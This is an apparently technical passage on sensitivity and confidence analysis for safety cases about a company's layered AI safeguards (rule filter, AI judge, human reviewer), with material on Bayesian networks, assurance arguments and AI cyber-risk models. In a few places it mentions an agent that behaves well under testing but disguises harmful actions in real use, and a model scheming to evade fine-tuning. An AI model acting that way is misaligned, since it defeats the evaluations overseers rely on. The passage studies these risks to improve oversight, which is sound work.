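A *sensitivity function* shows how a probability calculated from a Bayesian network changes as one number in its tables changes. The probability of any complete outcome is a product with one entry from each table, so a given entry x appears in it at most once. Adding up outcomes therefore gives a straight line in x. A conditional probability is one such sum divided by another:

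P(result | evidence) = (rx + s) / (tx + u)

The constants r, s, t and u depend on the rest of the network. If there is no evidence, the denominator is 1 and the function is a straight line. In the running example, P as a function of the share of hard actions is

P = 0.00056 + 0.0598h

and it reaches the company's limit when h is 0.024. The system passes only if fewer than about one in 40 harmful actions is hard.

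With evidence, the function is usually a curve. The judge's miss rate on actions that the filter has already missed is

(0.0003 + 0.299h) / (0.03 + 0.70h)

| Share of hard actions, h | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's miss rate after a miss by the filter | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Most of the rise happens before h reaches 0.10. The slope there is 0.88, and extending a line with that slope back to h = 0 would give a miss rate of 0.21, when the correct value is 0.01. Plotting the whole curve is therefore safer than reporting one slope, and it takes little computation because three runs of the network at different values of x are enough to determine the curve.

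If a variable has more than two values, changing one probability means changing the others too, since the probabilities must add up to 1. Analysts often keep the others in their original proportions, but this is an assumption, and the sensitivity function depends on it.

### Observing a variable and intervening on it

The company might want to know how much P rises when the filter fails. In a Bayesian network, this question has two answers. The analyst can *observe* that the filter has missed an action, or can *intervene* and switch the filter off:

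| | Judge's miss rate | P | Ratio to base P of 0.0065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter observed to miss the action | 0.302 | 0.061 | 9.3 |
| Filter switched off | 0.05 | 0.0105 | 1.6 |

An observed miss is evidence that the action was hard, and a hard action is also more likely to get past the judge. An outage provides no such evidence, because it lets ordinary actions through too. For maintenance planning, the filter's risk achievement worth (RAW) is therefore 1.6, whereas setting the filter to "miss" in standard network software gives 9.3. In a fault tree with independent basic events, the two calculations give the same RAW.

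To calculate the effect of an intervention on a variable, the analyst deletes all the arrows into that variable in the causal diagram and sets its value, written do(X = x). Koopmann et al. (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, stress that conditional probabilities alone cannot reveal causal effects. The analyst also has to know which way the arrows run. With a causal diagram, the analyst can sometimes use Judea Pearl's *do-calculus*, a set of rules, to calculate the effect of an intervention from ordinary observations.

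Gansch and colleagues illustrate the difference with a camera on a self-driving car. The weather affects both the brightness of an object and the camera's chance of missing it, and brightness also has an effect of its own. Their invented probabilities lead to these miss rates:

| Brightness | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
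| High | 4.8% | 5.9% |

The observed miss rate is lowest at high brightness, mostly because 83% of bright scenes are sunny, compared with 60% of all scenes. Setting the brightness to high in every kind of weather gives a higher miss rate than setting it to any other level. A designer who brightened the images based on the observations would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting the images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

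The same correction applies to importance measures. Gansch and colleagues define an *interventional risk reduction worth*, which divides P by its value after an intervention that sets a variable to its normal state:

IRRW = P / P(top event | do(X = normal))

In the larger example, with two sensors, the ordinary risk reduction worth (RRW) of concealment is 2.49, but the interventional version is 1.97. Scenes in which nothing hides the object also tend to have lighter traffic, so the ordinary RRW includes some of the benefit of lighter traffic.

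An influence can also reach the top event along more than one path. Heavy traffic hides objects from one sensor and interferes with the other directly. Gansch and colleagues calculate that the direct path alone produces 82% of the total effect, and the path through concealment alone only 2%. The remaining 16% appears only when both paths are active, because the system usually misses an object only if both sensors do. Better handling of concealment would therefore do little to reduce the extra risk from heavy traffic.

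All these results depend on the diagram. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows but to estimate the tables from data, since experts tend to be biased when they judge probabilities. But if the experts leave out a common cause, the calculated effect of an intervention can be as misleading as an observation. The company can avoid part of this problem by testing the judge on all harmful actions, including those the filter would have stopped. This measures both the 0.05 and the 0.302 directly.

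### Hybrid causal logic

A single Bayesian network may be impractical for a plant model with thousands of basic events. *Hybrid causal logic* instead connects three kinds of model. Event sequence diagrams, which resemble event trees, describe how an accident unfolds. Fault trees describe the physical system's contribution to it. Bayesian networks trace the causes back to people and organizations, where the link between cause and effect is rarely certain. *Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology for Risk Assessment*, a University of Maryland thesis, points out that these combined models contain significant interdependencies, which the analyst has to identify before solving the model.

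The solution combines the Bayesian network with a *binary decision diagram*, which turns a fault tree into a series of yes-or-no questions. Every path through the diagram is a separate outcome, so the analyst can multiply along each path and add up the results. If the events depend on each other, the Bayesian network supplies each probability given the answers so far. In the running example, the path on which all three layers miss has the probability

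0.9995 × 0.1 × 0.302 × 0.2 = 0.0060

where the 0.302 comes from the network. Adding the bypass gives 0.0065, the same as translating the whole tree. According to UM Ventures' *Hybrid Causal Logic*, a description from the university's technology office, the procedure works for any model of this yes-or-no kind with dependent variables.

The connection between the formalisms can still lose information. *Risk_OMT* (Vatn, 2011) describes two versions of one risk model. One version puts everything into a Bayesian network. The other uses a network only for background influences on risk and processes the fault and event trees in the ordinary way. The second version is probably easier to run, but if the network passes each basic event only its own probability, P in the running example falls back to 0.0015.

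Early work on the method concentrated on aviation. Thomas and Groth (2023) argue in *Toward a hybrid causal framework for autonomous vehicle safety analysis* that self-driving cars need a new framework because engineers developed most of the industry's safety standards and methods for other purposes. In a hybrid model of a self-driving car, an event sequence could run from a pedestrian stepping into the road to the car braking. A fault tree could cover the brakes and sensors, and a Bayesian network could represent the effect of fog on both the camera and the lidar.

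The company could use the same approach for influences that its fault tree leaves out. A shortage of security staff, for example, might make the reviewer hurry and also delay the scans for stray passwords. The reviewer's miss rate and the probability of a bypass would then rise together, although they look unrelated in the tree.

### Following a sensitivity across an interface

If one sub-model calculates the miss rates from h and another calculates P from the miss rates, the analyst can combine their sensitivities with the chain rule from calculus:

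dP/dh = (∂P/∂a × da/dh) + (∂P/∂b × db/dh)

The slopes of P are the Birnbaum importances of the filter and the judge, 0.0100 and 0.0200. The slopes of the miss rates are 0.70 and 0.40. The result is

0.0100 × 0.70 + 0.0200 × 0.40 = 0.015

But the sensitivity function for the whole network has a slope of 0.060, four times as large. The chain rule works only if the interface variables carry every influence that h has on P. Here they don't, because h also determines how often the two layers miss the same action, and the second sub-model's formula for P, which multiplies a and b, leaves this influence out.

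The remedy is to pass the joint miss rate, m = 0.0003 + 0.299h, instead of the two separate rates. The slope of P with respect to m is 0.1999, the reviewer's miss rate times the probability of no bypass, so

dP/dh = 0.1999 × 0.299 = 0.060

The error grows with the number of layers that share the cause. If the reviewer also misses hard actions more often, at the rates given earlier, the correct slope is 0.194. Passing three separate miss rates gives 0.0175, which is too low by a factor of eleven.

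An analyst who reports only relative sensitivities might wrongly conclude that the interface is sound. A 1% rise in h raises P by 0.91% in the full network with an independent reviewer, and by 1.0% in the model with separate rates. These figures are close because the second model underestimates both P and its slope with respect to h by about a factor of four.

A better check is to make a large change in the first sub-model and recalculate P both ways. If h doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, P rises to 0.0125 in the full network but only to 0.0036 with separate rates. For models too large to merge, the analyst can at least do this for the few inputs that seem likely to affect more than one layer.

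### Assume-guarantee contracts

An *assume-guarantee contract* states a condition on a component's inputs (the assumption) and a condition its output will meet whenever the assumption holds (the guarantee). In a probabilistic contract, the guarantee holds with a stated probability. Analysts can use a different method for each component, as long as each component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption.

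A contract for the company's filter might state that it misses at most 10% of harmful actions, assuming that no more than 10% of them are hard. The stated assumption makes the conditioning event explicit. If the share of hard actions rises to 20%, the contract no longer guarantees anything, although the filter still stops 83% of harmful actions. Bensalem and colleagues consider such all-or-nothing contracts unsuitable for language models and propose *robust* contracts, whose guarantees weaken gradually as the assumption fails. For the filter, a robust contract could state the miss rate as 0.03 + 0.70h, where h is the share of harmful actions that are hard. But most assumptions about a language model's behaviour have no convenient number like h, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure the distance between the meanings of two plans.

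Their architecture for AI agents has three layers, each with its own contract. They explain it with a care-home robot that has to visit three residents and bring them water if needed:

- The *user layer* checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions, the home's rules and ethical limits before the robot looks at its surroundings.
- The *operational layer* checks whether the current conditions are ones that the robot is certified for. It might block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
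- The *functional layer* controls the movement itself, for example by limiting the force of the robot's arm.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a design needs at least three separately certified stages to do all of this, because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. This argument seems convincing for a robot, but it is less clear for an agent like the company's, which acts through software commands and has no continuous movement to control.

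The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold. By the chain rule of probability, which is unrelated to the one from calculus, this has a probability of

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O)

where U, O and F are the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. Each factor corresponds to one stage. The factors are hard to estimate, however, because each step that an agent takes depends on the previous ones, so its steps do not count as independent trials. If a developer replaces the language model, the contracts can stay the same but all the probabilities need new measurements.

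### Checking whether the inputs can all be true

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate their formulas with one set of numbers. The guarantees hold with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the layers fail with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. Any given pair of layers fails together with probability 0.02, and all three with probability 0.004. *Inclusion-exclusion*, which adds the single failures, subtracts the pairs and adds the triple back, gives

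P(safe) = 1 − (0.23 − 0.06 + 0.004) = 0.826

For the chain rule, they use conditional probabilities of 0.94 for the operational layer and 0.96 for the functional layer:

P(safe) = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857

Both formulas are exact, so they can disagree only if their inputs are inconsistent. The inconsistency appears in the first two layers. If the operational guarantee holds in 94% of the cases where the user guarantee does, both hold with probability 0.893. At least one then fails with probability 0.107, and both fail with probability 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.107 = 0.043, more than twice the stated 0.02. With a joint failure probability of 0.02, the conditional probabilities would have to be about 0.916 and 0.949, and the chain rule would also give 0.826.

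The inputs are only illustrative, so the mistake does not affect the argument for three layers. But it would matter in a real safety case, since the probability of an unsafe outcome is 17.4% by one formula and 14.3% by the other. It would also distort a sensitivity analysis. Raising the joint failure rate of the first two layers changes the 17.4% figure but not the 14.3% figure, unless the analyst also updates the conditional probabilities.

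The paper's May 2026 version also contains a formula that uses only single and pairwise failures:

1 − 0.23 + 0.06 = 0.830

By Bonferroni's inequalities, this is an upper bound on safety, though Bensalem and colleagues present it as a lower bound. Adding the probabilities of the single failures counts a triple failure three times, and subtracting those of the three pairs removes it three times, so the total omits triple failures. The safety figure is therefore too high by their probability, 0.004.

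A valid lower bound from pairwise figures is *Hunter's bound*. For three layers, it subtracts only the two largest joint failure probabilities from the sum of single failures:

P(safe) ≥ 1 − (0.23 − 0.04) = 0.81

| Method | Result for P(safe) |
|---|---|
| Single failures only (Fréchet bound) | at least 0.770 |
| Hunter's bound | at least 0.810 |
| Inclusion-exclusion | 0.826 |
| Single and pairwise failures (Bonferroni) | at most 0.830 |
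| Chain rule with the stated conditional probabilities | 0.857 |

The chain-rule result lies above the upper bound, so a reader could have noticed the contradiction from the pairwise figures alone.

The reversed bound also affects the paper's sensitivity analysis, which assigns every pair of layers the same joint failure rate and varies that rate. At a rate of 0.03 the formula gives 0.860, and Bensalem and colleagues treat it as a valid lower bound up to a rate of 0.077, where it reaches 1. A lower bound of 1 would mean the system is certain to be safe, but its operational layer fails 10% of the time, so P(safe) cannot exceed 0.90. A joint failure rate of 0.077 is also impossible for any pair that includes the user layer, because such a pair can fail together at most 5% of the time.

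The paper is also inconsistent about whether correlated failures raise or lower the risk. The main text treats bounds that ignore positive correlation as too pessimistic, while the appendix states that a higher joint failure rate increases the true risk. The main text is right if the single failure rates stay fixed, because this architecture behaves like an OR gate, where positive dependence lowers the risk. The appendix's warning would be correct for redundant layers like the company's.

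The paper also claims that strengthening one layer can't make up for a weakness in another. This is true for large weaknesses but not for small ones. If the operational layer's conditional probability falls from 0.94 to 0.78, raising the other two factors to 0.99 brings P(safe) only to 0.77. If it falls only to 0.92, raising the functional layer's probability from 0.96 to 0.99 more than offsets the drop, giving a P(safe) of 0.865.

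The three starting probabilities also come from different settings. The user layer's 0.95 is based on tests of web, code and robot agents, and the functional layer's 0.92 on experiments with robots. For the operational layer, Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which language models failed to recognize 12% of out-of-domain questions, or 71% when an adversary disguised them. They chose 0.90 assuming a purpose-built checker and no adversary. Nobody has measured the three layers on the same plans, so it is uncertain whether the figures can validly be combined in one formula.

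An analyst can avoid contradictions by starting with a single table of all possible outcomes. Three layers that each hold or fail have eight outcomes, whose probabilities must be at least zero and add up to 1. The inputs to the inclusion-exclusion formula meet these conditions. They imply, for example, a probability of 0.064 that only the operational layer fails and 0.014 that only the user layer fails. The analyst can then calculate every marginal, joint and conditional probability from the same eight numbers. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes those numbers and recalculates everything else, so the different formulas for P(safe) always give the same result.

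## Testing the assumptions behind the numbers

A model's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still describe the wrong system. Varying the miss rates, or the dependence between misses, will not reveal a false assumption if no number in the model represents it.

### Four assumptions without a parameter

The company's result of 0.0015 depends on at least four such assumptions, one of which is that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks whether a system meets its safety requirements. They trace all of these accidents to the requirements, and often to the hazard analysis behind them. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of one faulty sensor. Hazard analysis is harder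 still for a general-purpose AI model, because its developer doesn't know all the settings in which customers will use it.

The case also assumes that tests resemble real use. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a self-driving car that has handled traffic lights correctly for many hours in the United States and Europe. It then encounters the horizontal, square lights of Québec, or follows a truck carrying traffic lights as cargo. The test results are now weaker evidence, though nothing else in the safety case has changed. An AI safety case that relies mostly on tests of the finished model, an approach that Feakins and colleagues criticize, has less other evidence to support it if those tests are unrepresentative.

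A third assumption is that the agent behaves in use as it did under evaluation. An agent that can recognize a test might disguise its harmful actions only in real use. More tests of the same kind would then make the company more confident, even though it would have learned nothing more about the agent's real behavior.

Finally, the argument has to be valid, meaning that its conclusions follow from its evidence. Suppose tests show that the judge flags 95% of harmful actions, and the safety case concludes that it stops 95%. That follows only if a flag blocks the action. Barrett and colleagues' checklist for developers writing a safety case includes this kind of mistake, in which a key term changes meaning partway through.

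### Supposing each assumption false

An analyst can rank these assumptions by supposing each one false in turn, recalculating P, and multiplying the change by the probability that the assumption really is false. The doubts in this table are invented, and the hard actions are those that the three layers miss 73%, 41% and 65% of the time:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | P if false | Doubt | Average increase in P |
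|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete | The agent has a second bypass, with a probability of 0.003 | 0.0045 | 3% | 0.0001 |
| Tests resemble use | Every layer misses twice as many actions | 0.0085 | 2% | 0.0001 |
| The agent behaves in use as in tests | It proposes only hard actions | 0.195 | 2% | 0.0039 |
| A flag from the judge blocks the action | The reviewer decides about flagged actions | 0.0245 | 3% | 0.0007 |

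The assumption about the agent's behaviour accounts for about four fifths of the total increase, yet it is one of the two that the company doubts least. A team that started with the assumptions it doubted most would leave this one until the end.

The order in which to check the assumptions also depends on how long each check takes. The last assumption ranks second, but someone could settle it in an afternoon by submitting an action that the judge is sure to flag and seeing whether it executes. Finding out whether an agent behaves differently when it believes nobody is testing it could take months, and might not give a clear answer.

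The hardest part is choosing what it means for an assumption to be false, because it can fail in many ways. The hazard list looks unimportant here only because the missing bypass works on just 0.3% of demands. If it worked on 5% of demands, the same 3% doubt would add 0.0015 and double the base figure, so it is worth calculating a mild and a severe version of each failure.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

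Suppose for simplicity that at most one of the four assumptions is false. The chance that something is wrong with the argument is then 10%, and P averages about 0.05 over the cases in which something is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula for combining such figures with the original result:

P(top event) = P(top event | sound) × P(sound) + P(top event | unsound) × P(unsound)

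For the company, this is

0.0015 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0064

This is about the same as the earlier average for a 5% chance that only the rule filter works. Ord and colleagues argue that a risk calculation gives only the first probability in the formula, the one that applies if the argument is sound.

"Probing the Improbable" discusses catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, and its test case is the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

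The correction matters when the product of the two doubts is comparable to the calculated probability. The same doubts of one in 1,000 would leave the company's 0.0015 almost unchanged. But for a target like aviation's, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, even a tiny doubt about the argument is larger than the target.

To make the chance of a flaw easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues split it into three parts. The *theory* has to be adequate, the *model* has to be an adequate application of the theory, and the *calculation* has to be correct:

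P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation)

In the running example, the theory is that protections behave like components with stable miss rates, and the model is the particular fault tree. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.99 give a 0.90 probability that the argument is sound.

Other fields provide some evidence of how often research and calculations contain errors. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the calculations.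 None of these rates comes from safety cases, and many of the errors counted would not change a conclusion.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an unsound argument might just as well overstate the risk, but they argue that when the calculated probability is extremely low, there is almost no room for the true value to be lower. This applies less to the company's figure of 0.0015, which could conceivably be too high. Even so, if the company's argument overstates the risk, P falls by at most 0.0015, whereas the failures in the table raise it by between 0.003 and 0.19.

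They also consider the objection that the method is hopeless because every argument might be flawed. A second, independent argument reduces the problem. Suppose the company also attacks the assembled system directly and gets the same result, and this argument also has a 10% chance of being unsound. The probability that both are unsound is then 0.01, and P comes to 0.00199, just within the limit of 0.002. But both arguments assume that the agent behaves in use as it did in tests. A second argument cannot reduce the 2% doubt about this shared assumption, which alone keeps P above 0.005.

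### Whether 0.0064 is only a guess

The obvious weakness of the 0.0064 is that both the 10% and the 0.05 are made up. Ord and colleagues admit that anyone is very unlikely to get accurate values for such quantities. A company could reasonably refuse to replace a figure based on test results with one based mostly on opinion.

The objection is right that 0.0064 is not a measurement. Comparing two systems by such figures would be a mistake if different people had supplied the doubts. But reporting 0.0015 as the probability of the top event also involves a guess, one that nobody believes, that the chance of a flaw is zero.

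Instead of choosing a value, the company can calculate how large the doubt can be before its claim fails. If P is 0.05 when the argument is unsound, the average reaches 0.002 at a doubt of about 1%. If P is only 0.01, the claim holds for a doubt of up to 6%, and if P is 0.2, only up to 0.25%. Confidence of 99% is hard to justify for an argument with four untested assumptions, so the exact figures make little difference to the decision.

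The same calculation works for each assumption alone, with the others taken as true:

| Assumption | Doubt at which P reaches 0.002 |
|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete | 17% |
| Tests resemble use | 7% |
| A flag from the judge blocks the action | 2.2% |
| The agent behaves in use as in tests | 0.26% |

These percentages still depend on the value P would take if the assumption were false, but not on anyone's estimate of the probability that it is false. Reviewers who put that probability at 2% and 20% can agree that it is above 0.26%. Their estimates affect the conclusion only when the plausible range includes the threshold. For the hazard list, reviewers with estimates of 10% and 25% would reach opposite conclusions, and the company would need more evidence.

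### How confidence passes up an argument

The doubts so far applied to whole assumptions. A more detailed approach is to assign a confidence level to every claim in the safety case and use those levels to calculate confidence in the top claim.

A safety case is usually a tree of claims, in which the top claim rests on smaller claims and the lowest claims rest directly on evidence. Each step needs a *side-claim*, which states why the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one. If a claim depends on all the claims below it, and the doubts about them are independent, the confidence in that claim is the product of the confidence in each claim below it.

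Multiplying the confidence in each claim pushes the result towards zero as the tree grows. With 99% confidence in each claim, the product is 0.90 for ten claims, 0.37 for 100 and 0.007 for 500. Splitting a claim into smaller ones can also lower the result, even if it makes the argument clearer and easier to check. If an analyst splits a claim held with 90% confidence into three held with 95% each, the confidence drops to 0.86.

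The low figures come from treating the doubts about each claim as independent. Suppose instead that all 100 claims rest on one test programme, which has a 1% chance of being worthless, and that they all hold if it isn't. Confidence in the top claim is then 99%, however many claims there are. Positive dependence raises confidence when an argument needs every claim, but lowers it when two lines of evidence are supposed to back each other up. Two independent lines with 90% confidence each give 99% together, but if both depend on the same doubtful test equipment, they may give only 90%.

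A more cautious method, the *sum of doubts*, subtracts all the doubts from 1. This is the lower Fréchet bound applied to claims instead of layers, so it holds however the claims depend on each other. For the 100 claims, it gives zero.

### Seven components of a cyber case

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on part of a safety case about cyber misuse. It was an *inability* argument, which tries to show that an AI system lacks the ability to cause the harm. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so this part of the case relies on a quick response. It claims that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days:

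| Component | Confidence in the claim, given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The three steps follow one another without delay | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The product of the last column is 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. They used hypothetical input values to test the method rather than any real system. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts doesn't need it. Without any assumption about dependence, the confidence could be anywhere from zero to 0.6, the lowest of the seven values.

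Barrett and colleagues followed Assurance 2.0, a method that includes a search for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt part of a case. One defeater was that past attacks have gone undetected for many weeks. Another was that executives under pressure might not follow the shutdown plan. They assumed that refuting the first would raise confidence in the detection claim from 0.6 to 0.85, which would raise the overall result from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the second instead would raise it only to 0.20.

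To decide which defeater to investigate first, they proposed a score:

Score = (probability that the defeater is true + effect on top-level confidence) / effort

With all weights set to 1, the defeater about detection scores 1.38 and the one about the shutdown plan scores 0.85. Adding the probability and the effect in the numerator is questionable, because the effects here (0.08 and 0.03) are so much smaller than the probabilities (0.75 and 0.65) that they hardly influence the score. If both took the same effort, a defeater that is 90% likely but has no effect on the top claim would outrank one that is 30% likely with an effect of 0.5. Multiplying the probability by the effect, as in the ranking of the company's assumptions, avoids this. Barrett and colleagues do recommend testing how sensitive the order is to the weights.

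They also looked for a repeatable way to obtain the probabilities. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played experts in 40 roles and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. The panel assessed eight defeaters from a published template for such a case. It gave seven of them probabilities of 62–73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning. Ten repeated runs gave similar results, but this doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since copies of one model can easily share the same mistake. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. It is uncertain whether that result carries over to questions about a company's internal behaviour.

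The calculation left out several dependences. Monitoring, updates and shutdown may share the same budget and staff, so a shortage would weaken all three. The decision to shut down depends on what monitoring has found. Time saved in one step can also be used in the next. If staff update the safety case in three days and the shutdown takes another three, the response still meets the seven-day deadline, even though the claim about a one-day shutdown is false. The multiplication treats that claim as necessary, although a slower shutdown can also meet the deadline.

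Defeaters can also depend on each other. One may be more likely if another is true, a single evaluation may settle two, or fixing one may make another irrelevant. Barrett and colleagues left a method for such cases to future work.

### Evidence that shares people and tools

Some of these hidden links are easy to record. Hobbs and colleagues started from a real incident in which engineers discovered, after issuing a safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that had used it. The tests supported claims on different branches of the tree, and the tree did not show that they had used the same equipment.

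An ordinary sensitivity analysis changes the confidence in one item at a time. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a complicated algorithm that has two independent pieces of evidence, a set of test results and a mathematical proof. They combine the two with a *noisy-OR*:

Confidence = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × (1 − x₂v₂)

Here x is the confidence that a piece of evidence is correct, v is how strongly it supports the claim if it is correct, and k is any confidence in the claim that does not come from the evidence. The tests have an x of 0.9 but a v of only 0.17, because no finite number of tests covers every case. The proof has a v of 1, but no expert has fully reviewed it, so its x is 0.5. With k at zero, the confidence in the claim is 0.58. Becoming certain about the test results would raise it only to 0.585, while raising x for the proof to 0.9 would bring it to 0.92.

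Hobbs and colleagues tagged each item of evidence to find links across branches. The tags record who produced the item, who approved it and when, what equipment was used, and how many pages it has. They tried this on a safety case with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence, for a system that controls a train's speed and brakes. A program looked for suspicious patterns, such as a long report approved too quickly.

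The program found that one approver, Jane Green, had signed off a 29-page verification report less than three hours after receiving it. It then lowered the confidence in everything else she had approved. She had approved almost all the verification reports, so confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68%. That figure depends on how far the confidence in each item was lowered, which Hobbs and colleagues do not report. The railway system and its staff were also invented for the example, so the figure shows how large such an effect can be but doesn't indicate its usual size.

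Checking one item at a time misses the effect of a doubt that applies to several items. Suppose the company's safety case depends on all three miss-rate estimates being right, and it has 95% confidence in each. The product of the three confidence values is 0.86. If doubts about one test set lower the confidence in that estimate to 60%, the product falls by 37%. If one red team wrote all three test sets and the doubts concern the team, all three values fall to 60% and the product falls by 75%.

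Tags reveal only the links that somebody thought to record, and there is no obvious limit to the list of possible tags. It could include the supplier of the test equipment and that supplier's own suppliers. Adding the tags by hand was tedious, although a company could take most of them automatically from its document system. Staff could also game the check. Hobbs and colleagues imagine an approver who doesn't read a report but waits a couple of days before signing it. For AI safeguards, useful tags would probably include the base model, the test set, the software that ran the tests and the person who labelled the results.

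### Whether confidence calculations can be trusted

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, doubted that calculations like these were ready for use. They examined 12 proposed methods, five of them based on Bayesian networks. Most proposers had supported their method with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer, and only two methods had any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then looked for a similar case in which the method gave an implausible result, and found one for nine of the 12.

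A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not that it usually does. Graydon and Holloway accept that a flawed technique might still do better on average than the alternatives, but showing this would take controlled experiments or historical studies. Until such evidence exists, they advise against using figures from these techniques to decide whether a critical system may enter service. They found no counterexample for an earlier noisy-OR method that Hobbs helped to develop, but they still place the burden of proof on the people who propose a method.

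Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, expect it to escape this criticism for two reasons reported by Barrett and colleagues. First, assessors calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument to be logically sound, so a high number cannot hide a broken step. Second, the calculations are deliberately conservative. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that the absolute values mean little, and recommend using the numbers only to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help.

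This reply avoids the worst errors, but it limits the confidence figure to comparisons. Such a figure cannot justify releasing a system, which is the use Graydon and Holloway asked about and much of the reason for calculating it. Comparisons can also go wrong if they ignore dependence, because two versions of an argument may have the same product even though one relies on a single approver throughout.

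If a developer needs a number to make the decision, Assurance 2.0 puts that number in the claim. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of 95% confidence that reliability is better than 99.9%. The developer then has to support that number directly with evidence about the system. The developer can also trade the strength of the claim against confidence in it, because a weaker claim is easier to hold with high confidence. The company might be able to defend a claim that P is below 0.02 much better than a claim that it is below 0.002.

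Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, try to improve the calculation. They replace each single confidence value with three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r results in favour of a claim and s against it, these are usually

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

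uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Eighteen passed tests and no failures give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Nine passes and nine failures give 0.45 each for belief and disbelief. A claim with no results has an uncertainty of 1. The method therefore distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence, whereas a single confidence value of 0.5 could represent either.

Every link in the argument also has its own values, which measure how well the lower claim supports the higher one. In the example, even complete belief in all the evidence leads to a belief of only 0.86 in the top claim, because each link adds a little uncertainty. The analyst can leave an assumption attached to a claim as an explicit condition, or vary the belief in it and recalculate the belief in the top claim. The company could then include an assumption such as "the agent behaves in use as in tests" in the safety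 case and test it like any other input.

This makes the doubts easier to see, but it doesn't answer Graydon and Holloway. The support for the method is again one small worked example, with three items of evidence and invented values. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas for combining claims assume that the evidence is independent, and that this is often untrue in real cases, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. Barrett and colleagues cite a set of 19 interviews with practitioners, in which 13 people viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

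The criticism has less force against findings that don't depend on the formula. For example, one person approved nearly all the verification reports, and that is true whether the loss of confidence is 30% or 70%. The developer can ask someone else to reread a sample of the reports without first agreeing on how to calculate confidence.

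## Sensitivity analysis in published AI risk models

Several research groups have published quantitative models of AI risk. These models mostly estimate real-world harm, such as the yearly cost of cyberattacks, whereas the company's safety case estimates how often its layers fail. The mathematics is similar, because the probability of an attack that succeeds only if every step works has the same formula as the probability of a joint miss.

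### SaferAI's cyber models

In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, published a general method and nine models of cyberattacks built with it. Murray and colleagues describe the method in six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of AI ability such as benchmark scores, ask experts how those scores would change each part, and combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

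The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the expected economic damage of each as a product of four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is also a product, with one term for each step of the attack, such as getting into a network. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Most estimates depend on the hardest task an AI system can solve in either Cybench, a benchmark with 40 security puzzles, or BountyBench, a benchmark with 40 real software flaws.

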